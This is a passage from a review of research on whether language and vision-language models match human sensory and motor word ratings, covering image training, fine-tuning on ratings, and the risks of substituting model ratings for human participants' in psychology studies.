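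SensoryVec is a doubtful measure of sensory knowledge, though. Opposites tend to have similar embeddings because they fit the same sentences (a ball can be big or small). Spelling and word frequency also affect how close embeddings are. Nearly all the models put "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", and "dry" closer to "wet" than to the rare word "waterless", but it seems unlikely that they had failed to learn that dry things aren't wet.

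Using the last layer may also have hidden what the models had learned, since Singh and Chopra found that human-like patterns weaken in the layers nearer the output. That could help explain why BERT, a much older and smaller model, beat all the newer chat models.

CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to their captions, scored highest on the visual adjectives, with 75.4% correct compared with 70.4% for BERT. This is the most encouraging SensoryVec result for images, but the lead is only about ten items out of 200, and CLIP has no text-only counterpart to compare it with.

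### Questions about colours, shapes and bodies

PerceptualQA, Yang and colleagues' other test, has 1,400 written multiple-choice questions with four options each. One question is how the hue of burgundy differs from red, and another is whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. The researchers wanted questions that people could answer by imagining the experience but that writers rarely discuss. The questions have no pictures, so text-only and vision-language models receive the same input.

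| Text-only model | Score | Vision-language version | Score | Change on visual questions | Change on other senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.25% | LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna 7B | 41.64% | +2.65 | +5.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.96% | LLaVA-1.6 Mistral 7B | 45.64% | +4.50 | −1.88 |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.36% | Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.00% | +1.85 | +1.12 |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.32% | Qwen2-VL 72B | 63.89% | +1.70 | +1.25 |

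The average gain is 2.32 percentage points. The vision-language model scored higher in all four pairs, both overall and on the visual questions, so a small benefit is more likely than none, although Yang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language models have no clear advantage. A Chinese version of the test gave a similar result for Qwen2 7B, with a gain of less than a point.

The size of the benefit depends on which text-only model is used for comparison. Qwen2-VL 7B had instruction training, but the Qwen2 7B in the table did not. Compared with the instruction-trained version of Qwen2 7B, Qwen2-VL scored 5.9 points higher on visual questions and 3.6 points lower on questions about the other senses. Training on images may therefore have improved performance on sight and reduced it on the other senses, or the results may reflect differences in the two models' instruction training.

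Either way, the gain is small compared with the gap between models and people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score of any model, 69.04%, compared with 86% for people. The human figure comes from seven graduate students, who between them answered a quarter of the questions twice.

| Type of question | Number | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour attributes | 200 | 66% | 70% |
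| Colours in nature | 200 | 88% | 75% |
| Geometry | 200 | 89% | 57% |
| Symbols | 200 | 93% | 45% |
| Body positions | 200 | 90% | 53% |
| Hearing | 100 | 88% | 92% |
| Touch | 100 | 88% | 90% |
| Taste | 100 | 86% | 92% |
| Smell | 100 | 90% | 93% |

Claude matched or slightly exceeded people on all four non-visual senses and on colour attributes. Nearly all of Claude's shortfall against people comes from geometry, symbols and body positions, which make up 600 of the 1,400 questions. Claude scored 51.5% on those three types, and people scored 90.7%. On the other 800 questions, Claude scored 82.2% and people 82.5%.

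The difficult questions have little to do with how strongly people experience things by sight. One is which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree rotation. Another is which way the lower part opens when a 3 is cut in half horizontally. A person can answer by imagining the digit and turning it, even if they have only ever felt raised digits. Yang and colleagues attribute the errors to spatial reasoning because they found no particular shape, symbol or body part that the models consistently got wrong.

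PerceptualQA doesn't show that models lack the kind of sensory knowledge the Lancaster questions cover. Its colour questions come closer to testing that knowledge, and on those, training on images gave the leading models no clear advantage. Qwen-Max, which Yang and colleagues class as text-only, had the best score on colour attributes at 85%, while no vision-language model scored above about 70%.

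Training on similar written questions made a much larger difference than training on images. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on 1,120 of the questions, its score on the remaining 280 rose from 58% to 79%. Its score on colour attributes rose from 57% to 100%, far above the human score of 66%. The model had probably learned the rules the question writers used to choose their answers, since it can't have learned to see colours better than people do. Similar fine-tuning did not help three smaller Qwen2 models, although the researchers used a lighter training method for those.

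### When the language model itself doesn't change

A matched pair can test the effect of training on images only if that training changed the language model. Meta made its Llama 3.2 vision models by adding an image encoder and new connecting layers to Llama 3.1, without changing the original language parameters. When there is no picture, the new layers receive no input, so the vision model should answer a written question almost exactly as Llama 3.1 does.

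Conde and colleagues included Llama 3.2 11B in their test of word ratings to see whether training on images improves the match with human ratings. It was one of the image-trained models that did no better on vision. Given how Meta built it, there was little reason to expect any improvement on single written words.

*Grounded Concreteness* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 70B with the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 vision model. Each model rated the concreteness of every word in a set of questions, and the vision model's ratings agreed more closely with people's. But the two models have the same language parameters, so if both read the questions without pictures, visual learning can't easily explain the difference.

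The scoring may have contributed. The measure, a symmetric form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares two spreads of ratings and is 0 when they are identical. The human spread comes from different raters judging the same word, while the model's comes from the same word appearing in different questions. A model could therefore match the human spread better just because its ratings vary more from question to question, even if it ranks the words no better.

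### Predicting how people read

In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026), Wu, Ma and colleagues compared matched pairs of models with brain scans and eye movements rather than ratings. The data came from about 50 adults who read 148 sentences from five articles on science and technology. The models received the same sentences without pictures.

When a language model processes a word, it gives each earlier word a weight, called attention, that controls how much that word affects the result. The researchers used these weights to predict how often readers' eyes jumped back from one word to an earlier one, and to predict brain activity during those jumps. Readers often jump back to resolve an ambiguity or connect two parts of a sentence. The researchers always tested the predictions on an article they had not used to fit them.

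| Pair | Predicting eye movements | Predicting activity across the cortex | Extra advantage on visual sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B | Vision-language model slightly better | Equal | Yes |
| DeepSeek 7B and DeepSeek-VL 7B | Vision-language model slightly better | Equal | Yes |
| Mistral 7B and Idefics2 8B | No significant difference | Equal | No |

The average difference between paired models was never more than 0.0014 on the Fisher scale. Wu and colleagues also showed statistically that it lay within 0.01 of zero, which is stronger evidence of equality than failing to find a difference.

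The last column is based on each sentence's visual strength, which is the average Lancaster vision rating of its main words. In the Qwen2 and DeepSeek pairs, the vision-language model's advantage in predicting brain activity grew with visual strength. But visual strength accounted for only 2.0% to 2.8% of the variation between sentences, after allowing for sentence length and the article. In a smaller Qwen2 pair, the vision-language model again predicted eye movements better, but the effect of visual strength was not statistically significant.

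The Idefics2 result probably reflects its training. Its developers adapted the language model with a method that makes only limited changes to its parameters, whereas the developers of Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL retrained the whole language model. Wu and colleagues used RSA to compare each pair's internal representations of the sentences. The similarity score was 0.95 for Mistral and Idefics2, 0.90 for Qwen2 and Qwen2-VL, and 0.81 for DeepSeek and DeepSeek-VL, so Idefics2 differed least from its text-only counterpart.

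Even in the other two pairs, images may not have caused the improvement. The vision-language models trained on 225 billion to 1.4 trillion additional tokens, some of them text. Many of these tokens presumably came from captions, which mostly describe visible things. A model trained on the captions without the pictures might also have improved on visual sentences.

A cleaner experiment would train two copies of the same text-only model for the same number of steps, one on captions with their pictures and the other on the same captions alone. Any difference between the copies on the Lancaster vision questions would come from the pictures. Wu and colleagues call for controlled training of this general kind.

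Earlier comparisons with brain scans conflict, as one would expect if the effect is small and depends on the task. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Anna Bavaresco and colleagues in which vision-language models predicted brain responses to single concept words better than language models did, especially when people also saw a picture. Another 2025 study, by Bavaresco and Raquel Fernández, used ratings of experience as well as brain scans and found that language-only models matched or outperformed models that, like CLIP, learn by matching pictures to captions.

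### Showing the model the picture

The comparisons between paired models test whether training on images improves answers to written questions. A vision-language model can also take an image as input with the question, which should help most when the text omits details needed for the answer.

GPT-4 didn't need images to closely match people's similarity ratings for plain colours. Marjieh and colleagues found that its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84 when the colours were given as hex codes and 0.79 when they were given as names. When the model saw images of two coloured squares side by side, the correlation was 0.77. This doesn't show that images are worse, because with images the model gave one answer instead of ten and received none of the rated examples that came with the text. Marjieh and colleagues expect that examples would have raised the image score.

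The coloured squares also only approximated what people had judged. People had rated 14 lights of particular wavelengths, which the researchers converted to screen colours. GPT-4 may have disagreed with people partly because it was shown slightly different colours.

Pictures matter more when a short description is not enough. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) tested such a case in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. They showed vision-language models photographs of 360 rocks, 12 from each of 30 types, and asked them to rate the similarity of every pair from 1 to 9. Few groups of volunteers could rate all 64,620 pairs.

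The researchers used multidimensional scaling, the method that had produced the colour wheel, to turn the ratings into an eight-dimensional map. They rotated and stretched the map to line up with properties that people had rated for the same photographs, and calculated a correlation for each property. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size, but only 0.32 for hue, meaning whether a rock looks reddish or greenish.

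GPT-4o's judgments apparently reflected the rocks' hue, but less strongly than other differences, so a map with eight dimensions left hue out. When Sanders and colleagues allowed the map ten dimensions, the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. Qwen2.5-VL 72B reached 0.75 with eight.

The team also used the maps to predict how people learn to classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had sorted 120 rocks into ten types. A standard psychological model predicts that people will group a rock with the known examples it most resembles. With distances from GPT-4o's map, this psychological model accounted for about 89% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 83.5% for a map based on human similarity ratings.

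Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map contains a lot of chance error, while GPT-4o rated every pair consistently. GPT-4o's better result therefore doesn't mean that it captures how people see rocks better than people do. Once the researchers added five more properties that people had rated, the two maps did almost equally well, at 92.8% and 92.1%.

The study includes no text-only model, so it can't show how much the photographs added. But it shows that vision-language models can compare particular samples much as people do, which the embedding model in Zhong and colleagues' experiment could not do from spoken descriptions of cloth. The good results with photographs of rocks don't extend to every subject. InternVL2.5, for example, gave different dishes nearly identical taste ratings.

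People also picture details that a sentence only implies. For example, a nail hammered into a wall is horizontal, while one hammered into the floor is vertical. Psychologists have found that people respond faster to a picture that matches the implied detail, and many take this as support for the grounded account of meaning. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?* (2024), Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott tested whether models trained on images and text also connect such sentences with the matching picture. The models were sensitive to implied colour and shape, but not to size, orientation or the loudness of a sound. Even for colour and shape, the models' scores did not fully account for people's responses.

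These results are mixed even for visual properties. Captions often mention colour but rarely mention which way a nail points, so learning to match captions to pictures gives a model little training signal about orientation.

### Sound, touch and movement

Images can't supply most of the sensory and motor experience that people rate in the Lancaster norms. A photograph of a drum shows its shape but not its sound, and a photograph of someone kicking shows only one moment of the movement. If the gap exists because models lack direct experience of a sense, the remedy would be to train them on data from that sense.

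GPT-4o, which was trained on sound, matched human judgments about hearing no better than GPT-4 did. This is the closest thing to a test for hearing, but as in the vision comparison, the two models also differ in other ways. The sound training may also have been mostly speech, which would teach a model more about voices than about thunder or breaking glass.

Yang and colleagues note that several research groups have connected touch sensors to language models. These systems can describe a surface that a sensor is touching, but that is a different skill from rating how strongly people experience "silk" by touch, which GPT-4 already did about as well as an individual person.

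Movement is the most important case, because models' ratings of it match people's less closely and a larger model doesn't reliably do better. Xu and colleagues suggest adding robot data to training and point to RT-2, a Google model that controls a robot arm. Google made RT-2 by training vision-language models further on recordings of a robot at work, so researchers could compare the models before and after that training, as they have done with images. No one seems to have published ratings from RT-2 or a similar model on the Lancaster motor dimensions.

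Such a test could also check whether practice at moving things improves a model's ratings, because RT-2's robot has an arm and a gripper but no legs. If it does, RT-2's ratings should be closer to people's than its parent model's are for hand and arm actions, with much less improvement for "kick" and "climb". If RT-2 improved equally on both, the extra training probably helped in some more general way, for instance by making the model better at following instructions.

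## Does training on human ratings close the gap, and can model ratings replace people's?

Training on a few thousand human ratings brings a model's answers much closer to people's, even for words outside the training set. But the benefit may not carry over to other kinds of question, and replacing human ratings with a model's could still change a study's conclusion.

### Training GPT-4o-mini on ratings

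To fine-tune a model on ratings, a program compares the model's rating of a word with the average human rating, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make that average a more likely answer. After thousands of these steps, researchers test the model on words they held back from training.

In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small vision-language model from July 2024. Each question covered one word and one dimension, such as how strongly people experience "apple" by seeing, and asked for a number from 0 to 5. The prompts had no calibration words. The team made three versions of the model:

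- The English version learned from Lancaster ratings of 2,358 words on all eleven dimensions, or 25,938 examples.
- The Dutch version learned from Dutch speakers' ratings of the equivalent Dutch words. These ratings cover only the six senses, which gives 14,148 examples.
- The question version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions in PerceptualQA, the test by Yang and colleagues.

The researchers tested the models on another 1,572 words in each language. They had kept each English word and its Dutch translation together when splitting the data, so the Dutch version had not trained on translations of the English test words. The table gives the RSA scores.

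| Version | English words, eleven dimensions | Dutch words, six senses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| English version | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Dutch version | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Training in either language helped greatly with the other, but each version did best in its own language. The English test overstates how much the training language matters, because it includes five body parts that the Dutch version never trained on. On the Dutch test, which covers only the senses, the gap between the two versions is about half as large.

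The Dutch version improved even on the body parts. Its RSA score for the motor dimensions alone rose from 0.105 to 0.345, compared with 0.140 for the question version.

### Results for each dimension

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's Spearman correlation with human ratings for vision was −0.08, so its ranking of words was almost unrelated to people's. After English training, its correlation was above 0.8 on seven of the eleven dimensions. For touch, the correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.83 with English training and to 0.77 with Dutch training. By the same estimate as for GPT-4, matching 0.83 would take the average of about five people's ratings.

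The article gives two different scores for hand action before fine-tuning, 0.51 and 0.14. Dutch training raised the score to 0.68, so the gain was either 0.17 or 0.54. The discrepancy matters because the hand is the only body part for which the text gives a figure for transfer from the senses.

Taste improved least, from 0.36 to 0.56 with English training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model had little to learn from, because people rate most words below 1 for taste and smell. The scoring may also be part of the problem. In the study that compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, the agreement between two groups of ten people on taste was only 0.47, so 0.56 may be closer to the highest achievable score than it seems.

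The researchers also measured the distance d between the model's eleven ratings of each word and people's. They converted it to a similarity score, 1/(1 + d), which averaged 0.16 before fine-tuning and 0.41 for the English version. These averages correspond to distances of about 5.3 and 1.4. Divided by √11, they give typical errors on one dimension of about 1.6 and 0.4 points on the scale from 0 to 5.

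The question version's average similarity stayed at 0.16. On hearing, interoception, smell, foot action and mouth action, it did no better than the original model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task matters, and that exposure to human judgments is not enough. But the question version was trained on far fewer examples (800, compared with 25,938), and many of its questions test spatial reasoning rather than the strength of a sensation. A fairer test would use the same number of examples and turn the ratings into questions, such as whether people experience "thunder" or "bread" more strongly by hearing.

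### What did the model learn about "shouter"?

Wu and colleagues illustrate the changes with the word "shouter", which people rate high on hearing and on action with the mouth. GPT-4o-mini's original ratings were fairly flat, without these peaks. The English version produced both peaks, the Dutch version came close to the same pattern, and the question version's ratings changed little.

One explanation is that the model already had the information and only learned to express it on the scale. A model trained on so much text had probably already learned that shouting is loud and involves the mouth. If "shouter" was a test word, as the rest of this analysis suggests, fine-tuning did not supply its ratings, so whatever the model used to tell it apart from other words must have come from its original training.

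The transfer from the senses to the body also fits this explanation. The Dutch version had not been trained on motor ratings, yet it improved on all five body parts. For hand and mouth action, it might have reused what it had learned about touch and taste, but the legs and torso have no obvious counterpart among the senses. Learning how to use the scale in general would help with all five. In their guide to collecting ratings from models, Conde and colleagues also describe fine-tuning as a way to adapt a model's output, with limited ability to add new knowledge.

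The other explanation is that the model learned new regularities from the ratings. Gupta and colleagues show how this could work with a simple method. They predicted a word's ratings by averaging the human ratings of the five words with the most similar Word2Vec embeddings, giving closer words more weight. This worked about as well as their neural network, with an average squared error of 0.015.

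Word2Vec embeddings contain no ratings for hearing, so the method gets them entirely from people's ratings of similar words. GPT-4o-mini could have learned in much the same way that words like "scream" and "yell" score high on hearing, then extended this to "shouter". Good predictions for new words therefore don't prove that the model had connected those words with the right sense before it was trained on ratings.

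The advantage of training in the same language also suggests that the model learned something from the ratings. English and Dutch speakers presumably hear shouting in much the same way, but they may use the scale differently or attach slightly different meanings to a word and its translation. A model trained on one group's ratings would learn how that group uses the scale and understands the words.

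Wu and colleagues favour a version of this second explanation, in which fine-tuning reorganizes the model's representations. They ranked the test words by how closely the model's ratings matched people's, before and after fine-tuning. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05 for the English version and −0.15 for the Dutch version. If fine-tuning had improved the ratings for every word by a similar amount, the rankings would have stayed much the same.

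However, learning to use the scale could also change the ranking. Suppose a model answers 3 for nearly every word. It will do best on words that people rate near 3. Once it starts using the whole scale, those words lose their advantage, even if the model represents every word as it did before.

The most plausible account combines the two explanations. The model learned from text that shouting is loud, and it learned from the ratings how people turn such facts into numbers. GPT-4o-mini may instead have memorized the published norms and learned to recall them through fine-tuning.

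An experiment with swapped labels could separate the two main explanations. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on the correct ratings and another on ratings with the dimensions exchanged, so that it learned, for example, to answer questions about hearing with people's ratings for touch. They would repeat this with 25, 100, 400 and 2,000 training words and test both copies on new words. Both copies would get the same practice in using the scale. If the model already connects words with the right senses, it should need far fewer words to learn the correct ratings than the swapped ones. If it needs about as many for both, it probably learns the connection from the ratings.

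### How widely does fine-tuning help?

Fine-tuning could save thousands of hours of rating. Conde and colleagues estimate that people give about 1,000 ratings an hour. At that rate, the roughly 8 million ratings behind the Lancaster norms took about 8,000 hours, and those for the 2,358 training words took less than 500. Researchers working on a language without norms could collect ratings for a similarly small set of words and have a fine-tuned model estimate the rest.

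Results for other word properties are mixed. Conde and colleagues report that training a model on 2,000 human ratings of the age at which people learn Spanish words made its estimates agree with human ratings as closely as different sets of human ratings agree with each other. The same number of ratings barely helped in English, possibly because the model's estimates were already good before training. When they fine-tuned a model on ratings of how familiar English words are, its estimates for Spanish, German and Dutch became gradually worse. The easy transfer between English and Dutch in the sensorimotor study may therefore not extend to every property.

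After fine-tuning, a model's score no longer measures what it can learn from ordinary writing, because it has learned directly from the ratings of people who see, hear and move.

### Repeating a study with a model's ratings

A model's ratings are much cheaper than people's. Trott paid about $320 for GPT-4's ratings across six datasets and estimated that one human judgment per item would have cost at least $329. Since norms usually need ten or more judgments per item, a full set of human ratings would cost about ten times as much.

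Model ratings that correlate highly with human ratings may still lead to different findings. Researchers can check this with a substitution test, running the same analysis on both sets of ratings and comparing the conclusions. Trott and Bergen ran one in August 2026 with GPT-4's ratings of ambiguous words in sentences. Those ratings had already reproduced the pattern of correlations between dimensions well (0.88).

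Their first substitution test concerned word senses. Some ambiguous words have unrelated meanings, such as "bat" in "furry bat" and "wooden bat", while others have related meanings, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each pair of sentences with the same word, Trott and Bergen calculated the cosine distance between the two sets of eleven ratings. The table shows the average distances implied by their statistical models.

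| Type of word | Meaning in the two sentences | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated meanings ("bat") | Different | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Unrelated meanings ("bat") | Same | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Related meanings ("lamb") | Different | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Related meanings ("lamb") | Same | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Both sets of ratings support the conclusion that a change of meaning increases the distance, and more so when the meanings are unrelated.

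The second test was less successful. In the human data, the meanings that come to mind most readily, called dominant meanings, also tend to have stronger links to the senses and the body. Trott and Bergen measured the overall strength of a meaning by combining its eleven ratings:

strength = ∛(r₁³ + r₂³ + … + r₁₁³).

Cubing gives the highest ratings most of the weight. A meaning rated 4 on one dimension, 2 on another and 0 on the rest has a strength of ∛(4³ + 2³), or about 4.2. A one-unit increase in strength went with a 0.28 increase in dominance when the ratings came from people, but only a 0.08 increase when they came from GPT-4. When the researchers measured strength by the highest of the eleven ratings alone, the link was clear with human ratings but not statistically significant with GPT-4's, so a psychologist who had only GPT-4's ratings might have concluded that there was no link.

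Random errors in GPT-4's ratings probably explain only part of the drop. Its strength scores correlated with people's at 0.70. If the two sets of scores had the same spread and differed only by random error, the link should have fallen only from 0.28 to about 0.20 (0.70 × 0.28).

The rest may arise because the analysis accounts for each word's overall strength, so the result depends mainly on differences between meanings of the same word. GPT-4 can get a good overall correlation by rating "roasted chicken" above "criminal case", without capturing how much more strongly people experience draining a pool than draining a budget. People may also rate a less familiar meaning as weaker because it is harder to imagine, which would not necessarily affect GPT-4.

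Trott's earlier substitution tests (2024) also gave mixed results. The sensorimotor distance between two uses of a word predicts how related people judge those uses to be. The coefficient for distance was −3.42 with human ratings and −2.36 with GPT-4's, but the two statistical models fit the relatedness judgments almost equally well. GPT-4's coefficient may be smaller in magnitude partly because its ratings of different meanings are farther apart than people's.

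The problem was more serious for emotional properties. For ambiguous words in the Glasgow norms, people's ratings of how positive and how exciting a meaning is had a correlation of 0.31, while GPT-4's had a correlation of −0.16. A researcher using GPT-4's ratings to study how the two properties are related would have got the direction wrong.

Conde and colleagues suggest that a model's ratings are of little use as a replacement for people's if the two correlate below about 0.7. By that standard, GPT-4's ratings of words in sentences would pass only for touch and smell. But the result for dominant meanings shows that even a correlation of 0.70 may not be enough, because the errors may still affect the comparison a researcher wants to make.

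### Why is an average easier to match than a person?

A person's rating depends on the word and also on their experience, how they use the scale and how carefully they answer. Suppose three people rate "saddle" for touch as 5, 3 and 1 because one rides every day, one used to ride and one has only seen horses on television. A model that answers 3 matches their average but is off by two points for two of them. A model given only the word has no information about which person's rating it is supposed to match.

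Averaging people's ratings removes much of this personal variation and leaves what people have in common, which is also what a model is most likely to learn from the writing of millions of people. Some researchers have therefore suggested that a model's answer captures the "wisdom of the crowd", where the average of many guesses tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses.

*Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* found that the average rating of a small number of people correlated better with published norms than GPT-4's ratings did. It took two people for how related two uses of a word are, three for concreteness, five to eight for how much a word sounds like what it means, and eleven for valence. A model trained on the words of millions of people is therefore far from equivalent to a survey of those people.

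Combining human and model ratings can work better than using either alone. Suppose each person's rating has an error with variance s², so the average of n people has an error variance of s²/n. If a model is as accurate as the average of k people, its error variance is s²/k. Provided the errors are independent, a simple average of the two has an error variance of

¼ × (s²/n + s²/k).

This is smaller than s²/n when n is less than 3k. A model worth two people should therefore improve the average of up to five people but worsen the average of seven or more.

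The experiments fit this calculation well. GPT-4's concreteness ratings were worth those of two to three people, and averaging them with people's ratings helped for groups smaller than six. Its relatedness ratings were worth those of one to two people, and averaging helped for groups smaller than four. With larger groups, counting the model as one more participant is better, because its influence then shrinks as the number of people grows.

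### What is lost without variation between people

An average rating of 2.5 could mean that everyone gave a word a middling score, or that half gave it 0 and half gave it 5. In the second case, nobody's rating was close to the average. The split might be between riders and people who have never touched a saddle, or between people who thought of different meanings of an ambiguous word. A researcher who has only a single number from a model can't tell these cases apart.

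Researchers also need the spread of ratings, not just the average, to judge whether a difference is large. Trott and Bergen measured how much the sentence around a word changes its ratings compared with the Lancaster norms. They divided each change by the standard deviation of the Lancaster ratings, because a half-point change means more if the original raters nearly all agreed than if they were widely divided.

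If a researcher asks a model the same question 100 times, the answers all come from one system, and their spread depends on the temperature setting. Treating them as answers from 100 participants would make the results look far more certain than they are. Conde and colleagues consider it an open question whether models can capture differences between individuals at all.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. In the Dutch study by Speed and colleagues, blind participants gave higher ratings for touch than sighted people did, and a model trained mostly on sighted people's writing would probably not reproduce this difference. Fine-tuning on ratings from a particular group might help, but researchers would first have to collect them.

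For these reasons, Conde and colleagues recommend using model ratings only to supplement human ones, after checking the model against people on a sample of words. Trott warns that without regular checks, datasets could drift towards the models' biases, such as GPT-4's tendency to rate opposites as too similar.
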